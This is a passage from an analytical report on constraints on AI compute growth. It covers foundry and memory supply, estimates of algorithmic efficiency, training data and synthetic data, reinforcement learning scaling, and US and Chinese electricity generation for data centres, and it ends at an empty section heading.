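Other foundries (companies that make chips designed by others) could make some of these chips. Samsung has won orders from Tesla and joined Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, and the US government supports Intel. But TSMC has about 90% of advanced production, so doubling everyone else's output would add only about 10% to total supply. New foundries would also need EUV machines from ASML. Intel can help sooner with packaging, since Google and Amazon are already adopting its alternative to CoWoS for some of their chips.

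Older processes offer extra capacity in the short term. Blackwell, which uses N5, was still due to outsell Rubin in 2026. Dean estimates that moving from N5 to N3 improves a chip by a factor of 1.7, so a company that can't get N3 wafers could still get roughly 60% as much compute from each N5 wafer. But the older chips use more electricity for the same work and need at least as much HBM per H100-equivalent. TSMC has also decided to convert N5 equipment to N3, which will remove some of this spare capacity.

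Better yields, meaning fewer defective parts, can't increase packaging output much. TSMC already gets more than 98% good units from its current CoWoS process, according to 周. HBM4 yields have more room to improve, because manufacturers struggle to make enough stacks that reach the speed Nvidia wants. Nvidia could get more memory by accepting slower stacks, but its chips would then spend more time waiting for data.

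Higher prices can move existing wafers from phones to AI within months. Their largest effect takes several years, because it comes from building more fabs and EUV machines, as TSMC, Micron and ASML plan to do. The N3 shortage is therefore mostly a delay, which arose because TSMC invested too late. The EUV limit slows growth for longer, because even a determined expansion by ASML adds only about a fifth to the machines in service each year.

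How much manufacturers build also depends on whether they believe demand will last. NOWnews reports that TSMC sent staff to the United States to check whether the cloud companies that buy from its customers were building data centres and had the electricity to run them. TSMC was satisfied with what it found and is building or planning nearly 20 fabs. SK hynix is more cautious. It expects a shortage through 2030 but says it will adjust the size and timing of its investments to demand and profitability.

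## Algorithms and training data

Over the past decade, developers have greatly reduced the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. If they continue, better algorithms might make up for a shortage of chips. However, developers who have enough chips may lack the training data to make good use of them.

### What algorithmic efficiency measures

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's should match a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading,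 because efficiency gains from better training data are also included.

Cheaper hardware gives a developer more FLOP per dollar, while algorithmic efficiency reduces how many FLOP the developer has to buy. Shorter number formats count as a hardware improvement because they make each operation faster without reducing how many are needed.

The price of using a model depends on hardware, algorithms and the seller's profit margin. Suppose the price per token falls to a sixth in a year. If cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.4 and a lower margin for another 1.4, better algorithms account for a factor of only about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate of this kind, also about 3x a year, based only on open models and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. But that figure concerns the cost of running models, so it can't confirm a similar estimate of training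 efficiency.

### How researchers estimate it

One method is to choose a performance level, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. The slope shows how fast the required compute is falling. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date across many AI models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) mainly used the second method, on models from 2012 to 2023. It reports that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put the results of many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

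Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, fitted trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarises his results. Anson Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 estimate and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed all this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and added his own best guess.

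| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x with updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x, depending on how the slopes are averaged | 2x to 200x around Scher's own forecast of 20x |
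| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Some of the differences come from what the researchers measured. The 2024 estimate excludes post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much from post-training as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. It is also easier for a developer to catch up than to lead, because it can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers.

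Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the chosen performance level. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a well-known estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms look less important. It might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms then seem to explain nearly all the progress.

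The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models implies an efficiency gain of more than 200 million times a year (5¹²). The statistical method avoids such absurd results but needs stronger assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho accepts that this is false and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower than his paper's figure.

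Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. This particularly affects Scher's results. In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Scher pointed out that gains were still 16x to 26x a year at three performance levels unaffected by some disputed models. An overall gain of several times a year seems likely, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

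### Where the gains come from

If algorithms became 10x more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this implausible because the two models' designs are fairly similar.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the gains. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components changed the compute needed by less than 2x. All the improvements combined, including the switch to Transformers, reduced it by 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

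In experiments with models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers, the newer design that replaced them, to reach a modest level of accuracy. To reach a higher level, they needed 29 times as much. The advantage of switching to Transformers therefore grows with the size of the training run, while most other improvements help small and large runs about equally.

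Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

- Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a gain of 352x.
- Balancing model size and training data according to the Chinchilla scaling law gives 3.7x.
- All the improvements that don't depend on scale give 2.6x.

Together these gains multiply to about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer who had kept training small models would have seen far less progress, perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

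This also makes the growth rate of efficiency depend on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger sparse Transformers without inventing anything new. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers, which are about half as efficient at every size.

The main weakness of this study is that its experiments were small. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes would still explain most of the gain if the measured difference between LSTMs and Transformers were off by 25%, but nobody has tested whether the pattern holds at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data or post-training.

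Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data explains most of the gains. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data alone made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made training about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times per year, which is much less than the product of the separate gains.

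Patel and Han warn that small models benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered data, because they can't absorb as much text. They also think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that would have ruined them. Their results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because model design may matter more at larger scales.

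### Can better algorithms replace missing hardware?

Suppose a shortage of chips stopped training runs from growing. The argument that AI could carry on without more hardware rests on three premises:

1. Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving.
2. The improvements don't themselves require ever more compute.
3. Developers use the savings to get by with fewer chips instead of spending them on larger runs.

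The third premise is necessary only for the claim that demand for chips would fall. Models could keep improving without it.

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 5x a year, so even fast algorithmic progress would not fully replace that growth. The table measures progress by growth in effective compute. The last column shows that growth if algorithmic progress runs at half its usual speed when training compute is flat, a possibility that Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises.

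| Usual efficiency gain | Growing compute | Flat compute, same efficiency gain | Flat compute, half-speed algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 15x a year | 3x (41% of the usual pace) | 1.7x (20%) |
| 10x a year | 50x a year | 10x (59%) | 3.2x (29%) |

The percentages compare growth on a logarithmic scale. If training compute stopped growing, progress would probably continue at a fifth to three-fifths of its recent pace.

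Some past gains will be hard to repeat. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Rapidly growing research teams have also helped improve efficiency, with staff numbers at leading developers growing two- to threefold a year.

AI systems could take over more of that research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that doubling cumulative research effort raises efficiency by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7 (an exponent of 1.2 to 1.9). Returns that high could let AI systems doing research speed up their own improvement, if nothing else held them back. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without more compute or staff if each one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity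 by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase is 9% and rising, which would not yet be enough.

### Do experiments need more compute?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. A chip shortage would therefore also slow the search for better algorithms, unless researchers could make up for fewer experiments with more thought.

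Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily extra researchers can replace missing compute. A high value means that they largely can, and a value near zero means that they can't. The table shows how much total research effort would grow if research labour increased while compute stayed fixed. As an illustration, it gives compute and labour equal weight.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
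|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, these companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

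But research on a larger model may need larger experiments. In a second version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could afford, rather than by FLOP. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour couldn't replace experiments at all.

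We can't tell from the data which version is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, which they admit could make the result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings "inconclusive".

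The best argument for substitution is that researchers can design experiments more carefully and extrapolate from small ones. This seems most promising for improvements that work equally well at every scale. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most valuable ideas can also look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. Researchers without large amounts of compute could then miss an advance as important as the Transformer.

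### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek poses the strongest challenge to the view that hardware is indispensable. Despite US controls on the chips it could buy, it came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months of its release, apparently with less training compute.

General progress explains part of this. If the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of 10 each year, it falls by a factor of 2.2 in four months. At Scher's faster catch-up rates, it falls by a factor of 2.5 to 3.9 in that time.

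DeepSeek may also have used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute. Such comparisons leave out the compute that went into the stronger model. Distillation also can't produce a model far better than the one it learns from, so it is much less useful to the leading developer. Ho thinks distillation may have helped DeepSeek a lot but doesn't believe it explains all of the catching up by Chinese developers.

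DeepSeek shows that good engineering can make up for a shortage of chips when a stronger model already exists. It is weaker evidence that the whole industry could keep advancing without more hardware.

Developers didn't respond to DeepSeek's cheaper training methods by buying fewer chips. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, although demand might have grown even faster without DeepSeek's methods. Algorithmic improvements that bring greater gains in larger training runs even make those runs more attractive.

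### Is there enough data for larger runs?

Larger training runs are worthwhile only if developers have enough data for them. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would need a model with 41 trillion parameters and about 820 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, used 40 trillion tokens.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available for training by 2030. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, and Epoch expected it to grow by half. Images and video could add about 400 trillion tokens, while audio adds little. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and an efficient model might need only 22 tokens for each image or second of video.

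The upper end of the range comes from taking high estimates for text and images, doubling them to allow for growth, discarding 80% as low quality and using the rest ten times, so it includes repeated tokens. The 820 trillion tokens are about twice the lower end, so a dense model of this size would probably have enough data if images and video prove useful.

Sparse models need more. *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments in which a model that used an eighth of its parameters at a time needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. At one thirty-second, it needed six times as many. The essay combines these results with Meta's finding that 40 tokens per parameter, not 20, worked best for Llama 3:

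| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 820 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 1,150 trillion |
| Sparse, one-eighth active | 120 | 2,000 trillion |
| Sparse, one thirty-second active | 240 | 2,800 trillion |

Developers often exceed the Chinchilla ratio of training data to model size, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Patel and Han put the ratio for frontier models at up to 100 times the recommended level. At 100 times the ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 8,200 trillion tokens. But a developer short of data could choose a larger model and accept higher running costs, so this practice alone doesn't limit training.

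### Repeated and synthetic data

Developers can use the same text more than once. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that repeating data up to about five times is almost as good as having five times as much new data, and that up to 15 repetitions are still somewhat useful. If filtering left 100 trillion tokens of good text, the dense model at the Chinchilla ratio would have to train on each token about eight times, and the sparsest model 28 times. These limits come from experiments that used fewer than a trillion tokens, so they may not apply to frontier runs.

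Developers could also filter their training data less. Patel and Han suspect that large models learn more from a big dataset of mixed quality than from many repetitions of a small, clean one. If so, frontier models could use more of the web than small experiments suggest.

Developers can also have AI models write new training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. In programming, for example, a model can write many solutions, and the developer keeps only those that pass a set of tests.

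Epoch AI considered a developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing one. Letting the existing model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per answer, but raises the answer's quality to roughly that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating the new model's whole dataset this way would take about as much compute as training it. A shortage of human text would therefore roughly double the compute needed rather than end the growth of training runs.

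That estimate is speculative. AI output is harder to check outside mathematics and programming, and models trained mostly on AI-written text can get worse. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does less well than a mixture with some human data. It also thinks limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept AI progress at its usual pace in 2025. The data shortage therefore lowers the return on pretraining and pushes developers to use their compute in other ways, but is unlikely to stop progress.

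### Does reinforcement learning use compute well?

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers instead of a huge collection of text, so it could use much of the compute that pretraining can't. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that this is a good use of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he examined published results for OpenAI's reasoning models and concluded that spending 10,000 times more compute on reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times more compute on its answers.

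His essay *How well does RL scale?* extends the comparison to pretraining:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before.
2. Two earlier estimates suggest that about 1,000 times more inference compute brings a similar gain.
3. Reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would take 1,000,000 times more compute to match one such step.

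Ord calls this an educated guess. If the compute used for reinforcement learning grew 5x a year, a millionfold increase would take almost nine years. It could grow faster at first because it started as a very small share of training compute. But once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total.

The strongest evidence against Ord's pessimism is how much models have improved. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came entirely from reinforcement learning and other post-training. *Slowdown After 2028* disputes this, saying o3 probably used a newer base model. Even if SemiAnalysis is right, Ord can reply that these were the easy gains from a low starting point.

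Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that Ord had few data points and that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could never solve before, however long it was allowed to think. That last point is disputed. *Slowdown After 2028* cites tests in which the original model, given up to several hundred attempts, solved more problems than the version with extra training. In those tests, training made the model more reliable but didn't expand what it could do.

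Research from 2026 describes the returns more precisely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas. In the simpler one, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a model's score. The other allows for a ceiling:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Both formulas fit the results very well, because most training runs are too small to get close to the ceiling. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the tested compute in mathematics, but less so in programming and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its predictions at ten times the original compute and uses them to set up a run at 100 times the original.

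Equal gains from each doubling are consistent with Ord's view that large improvements require enormous increases in compute. But his figures of 10,000 and 1,000,000 are far outside the range where anyone has shown such formulas to be reliable. A better method can also change the slope of the curve.

If Ord is right, developers would have less reason to enlarge their training runs but would still need at least as many chips. He expects most further gains from this kind of training to come from models that reason at greater length, which uses more compute for each answer. Demand would shift from training to inference, where memory supply matters more than FLOP/s.

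## Generating enough electricity

Developers need electricity to run their chips, whether for training or inference. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Researchers at Epoch AI think most people exaggerate the problem. Much of the dispute is about generating electricity in power plants, which is a separate problem from carrying it to data centres through lines and transformers.

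### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) uses one gigawatt-hour of energy every hour, or 8,760 a year. Power plants have to match demand at every moment, so AI can strain a grid even if it uses only a small share of the electricity generated in a year. Data centres of all kinds use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they are clustered in a few places, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

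Rated capacity is the most that a plant can produce or a data centre can draw, and the average is usually much lower. According to Epoch AI, US power plants have a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW but produced only 477 GW on average in 2023. Demand varies with the hour and the season, and solar panels and wind turbines depend on the weather. Epoch's estimates of data centres' average use range from 40% to 60% of capacity.

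### How much power a training run needs

In 2024 Epoch estimated how much power the largest training run would need in 2030:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. At a peak of about 1,700 watts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, the total was 27 megawatts (MW).
2. If training compute kept growing about 4x a year, a run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama.
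3. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2, and longer training by a factor of 3. Together that makes 24.
4. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is roughly 6 GW.

Longer training reduces the power a run needs but not its energy, because it spreads the same work over more days. Llama trained for 72 days, and the 2030 run would take three times as long, or about 216 days. If it took only 72 days, it would need about 17 GW instead of 6 GW. At a constant 6 GW, the 216-day run would use about 31,000 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7% of what US plants produce in a year. Epoch also assumed that chips become 28% more efficient each year. At 40% a year, the 216-day run would need about 3 GW.

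Later forecasts are similar. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, estimates that the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. The power for such runs has grown 2.2x a year since 2018, and at that rate 150 MW in 2025 would become almost 8 GW in 2030. EPRI expects somewhat faster growth because developers can't keep lengthening their runs as quickly as before. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projects 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. All these figures rely on Epoch's data, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

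Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* showed in August 2026 that the largest training run in Epoch's database drew just over 100 MW. Developers have disclosed too little about their newest models for anyone to tell whether growth has slowed.

A 6 GW training run would need nearly all the capacity of the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee dam, the largest US power plant. Even large aluminium smelters, which are among the most power-intensive factories, draw only about 1 GW each. But developers can split a run across sites, so the total supply of electricity matters more than the supply at any one site.

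### How much power AI uses in total

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. That fits the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, at about 1.5 kilowatts each. EPRI's estimate for the United States in August 2025 was only 5 GW, which now looks much too low because a large share of the world's AI chips are in the US. EPRI expected more than 50 GW there by 2030, while Ostrovsky thinks US AI data centres could need 100 GW if growth continues. All of US industry used 120 GW on average in 2025.

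Chip sales give a rough idea of how fast electricity demand could grow. The industry added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, equivalent to 5.2 million B200s. Epoch found that chips account for about 40% of a data centre's power, so each B200 needs about 3 kilowatts in total, and the year's additions needed about 16 GW. If that demand grows about 1.8x a year, as current trends imply, new chips would need 28 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 90 GW in 2028. A continued shortage of N3 wafers or memory would keep demand below these figures.

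### The case that generation will stop growth

The argument has three premises:

1. Demand for electricity from data centres will grow as fast as forecasters expect.
2. New power plants can't keep pace.
3. Developers have no affordable alternative to waiting for those plants.

Construction plans support the first premise. McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that companies are building US data centres fast enough to need almost 30 GW of additional power each year.

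The consultancy Wood Mackenzie calculates that the US needs 16.4 GW of new gas plants a year through 2035 to meet projected demand, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. The US added only 4 GW a year between 2023 and 2025. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic region, data centres have committed to 78 GW of demand, but the new plants in the pipeline have an accredited capacity of only 36 GW. Accredited capacity is the amount of power the grid operator expects a plant to contribute when supplies are tight.

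The PJM figures compare future demand with new supply, so they leave out any spare capacity in existing plants. They also leave out plants that nobody has proposed yet, and they include committed data centres, some of which may never open. But PJM does have a shortage. Works in Progress reports that in 2025 PJM couldn't buy enough future capacity to meet projected demand.

*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Howden calculates that power to US data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2%. The 19% applies to a much smaller quantity. Data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, or 60 GW if the total was 1,200 GW. Growth of 19% would add about 11 GW in the following year, while growth of 2% would add 24 GW to the grid. If both rates continued, it would take until the early 2030s for data centres to need more new capacity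 each year than the whole grid adds. This comparison leaves out other new users and plant closures.

Howden also estimates that if data centres' share of grid capacity stayed at 5% through 2030, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid. But their share doesn't have to stay at 5%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres could use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028.

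The US has built few power plants in recent decades, partly because it didn't need them. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune (2026) that the industry "got out of practice" during 25 years of little growth in demand. He attributes about half of today's growth to data centres and the rest to electric vehicles, heating and new factories.

Low electricity prices can also hold back the construction of power plants. Wood Mackenzie says electricity in Texas sells for $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, while new gas plants need $78 to $100. An AI company could offer a plant's owner a contract at the higher price, so low market prices are an obstacle only if buyers can't afford to pay more.

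### Whether developers can pay for more power

In the December 2025 Epoch AI essay "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky makes a similar case in a guide, also from Epoch, accepting that demand may grow very quickly but disputing the other two premises, mainly because electricity costs little compared with chips.

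In Epoch's design for a 10-gigawatt training run, the data centres and racks would cost $240 billion, or $24 billion per gigawatt. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* reports that a gas plant costs more than $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago. At $3 billion per gigawatt, the plant costs an eighth as much as the data centre it supplies. If the plant's price doubled, the combined cost would rise by only 11%.

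Waiting for power can cost more than building a gas plant. The racks account for about $15 billion of the $24 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, each year without power wastes $3 billion, the full price of the gas plant.

In its 2024 study, Epoch expected a higher cost, with the infrastructure to power a training run costing about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. That would slow a developer with a fixed budget, but one that can afford the chips could probably afford the power too. This argument is convincing for a single company, but it applies to the whole industry only if higher prices lead suppliers to make more equipment.

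### Gas turbines and on-site generation

Many developers have turned to on-site generation, usually with natural gas, to avoid waiting for the grid. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, expect data centres to demand more electricity than the grid can supply, but they think gas turbines are well placed to fill the gap.

Turbines are scarce too. Kaufman (2025) reported in February that GE Vernova, the leading US manufacturer, had roughly a decade of orders. New customers may not have to wait that long, because the company can expand production, but Energy Intelligence also describes a backlog of several years. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that gas turbines and reciprocating engines, which drive generators with pistons, are even harder to get than large transformers.

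*The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, forecasts that turbines and engines will supply most new power for AI over the next two to five years. New nuclear plants and long transmission lines would take five to ten years. If gas has to meet the demand that Wood Mackenzie projects, the US must build gas plants four times as fast as it did from 2023 to 2025, which would require many more turbines.

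On-site plants also have technical problems. Because the chips in a training run work in step, a site's demand can jump or drop almost instantly. According to Wood Mackenzie, these swings can damage turbines and engines. Batteries can absorb them, but they wear out quickly when used this way and must respond faster than most commercial equipment can. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators in case one fails. It needs gas delivered too, and The Information reports that one US project found the gas pipeline already full.

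US interconnection queues contain more than 90 GW of proposed power plants that would be built next to the users they supply. Wood Mackenzie thinks only the largest and most capable companies can make such projects work. Those companies own much of the world's AI compute, so this limit matters less for the total growth of compute than for smaller firms.

### Colossus in Memphis

The best-known test of on-site generation is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. In *AI's power problem*, Mytton describes it as a cluster of about 300 MW and 200,000 chips that xAI built in 122 days. Ostrovsky puts the capacity built in those 122 days at 140 MW. Epoch's data support the smaller figure, showing 139 MW of capacity in September 2024 and 278 MW the following February.

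xAI's site drew about 150 MW, equal to 5% of the local utility's peak demand. When xAI doubled the number of chips, it used gas generators while it waited for a larger grid connection. EPRI cites a June 2025 news report that xAI faced a lawsuit for running more than 400 MW of gas turbines without permits. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

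Colossus shows that a determined company can power a large site within months, but it is weaker evidence that the whole industry can do the same. Powering one year's 16 GW of new AI capacity would take more than 100 projects of 140 MW each, all competing for the same turbines. Developers that first obtain permits and install pollution controls would also need more time than xAI did.

### Solar power and batteries

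Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine shortage. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power*, Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan programme under President Biden, calls them the only way to meet the growth in demand. Neil Chatterjee, an energy regulator in the first Trump administration, broadly agrees but thinks the country will also need some gas.

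Solar panels produce power only during the day, so a data centre needs far more solar capacity than its demand. If panels average 20% of their rated output, a site that draws 1 GW around the clock needs about 5 GW of panels, and roughly 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through the night. At $100 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries alone would cost $1.8 billion.

That is affordable next to a $24 billion data centre, but the site would still run short after several cloudy days. Ostrovsky points out that today's storage systems discharge within a few hours. Solar power is therefore most useful alongside gas or a grid connection, where it saves fuel and reduces how often the other source must run at full power.

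### Users who cut demand at peak hours

Grids need enough power plants to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest, and some of those plants stand idle for the rest of the year. A new data centre requires more plants only if it draws power during those hours. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the US grid could serve if the new users cut back during those hours.

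The study estimated that 76 GW of new demand could be added if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. Ostrovsky notes that this is close to the power US data centres might need in 2030. The cuts would equal about 22 hours of consumption at full load each year. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the study's result as roughly 100 GW, presumably with somewhat larger cuts.

The average cut would last 1.7 hours. A 1-gigawatt site could get through it with 1.7 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which at $100 per kilowatt-hour would cost less than 1% as much as the data centre. The operator could also pause training or answer users more slowly. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, an advisory board to the US energy secretary said companies could send some inference work to regions with more spare power.

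This is the strongest argument against the third premise, because using spare capacity requires no new power plants at first. But companies can use that capacity only once, and at McKinsey's rate of 30 GW a year, 76 GW would last about two and a half years. Even if the estimate is right, local power lines may not be able to carry the extra load.

Few data centres cut their demand this way yet, and Ostrovsky says they would already be doing it if it were easy. Wood Mackenzie says grid operators see flexible connections as a stopgap until they can offer uninterrupted service. Even so, a stopgap of two or three years would give manufacturers time to build more turbines.

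### China's yearly additions

China shows how quickly a country can add generating capacity. It connected 429 GW in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to an analyst quoted by Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, and coal and gas plants made up 54 GW. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) cites a lower International Energy Agency total of about 370 GW.

*China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025, while the US added 53 GW of generation and storage. These figures are not directly comparable, and wind and solar plants produce far less on average than their rated capacity. But if the new Chinese plants average 20% of their rated capacity, they produce about 87 GW, almost three times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

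The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and reported that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). China has more trouble getting advanced chips than electricity. Its record of building power supply shows that slow growth isn't inevitable. In the US, Anthropic blames delays of several years on overlapping permits, approvals for transmission lines and grid connections.

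### Whether electricity is already slowing growth

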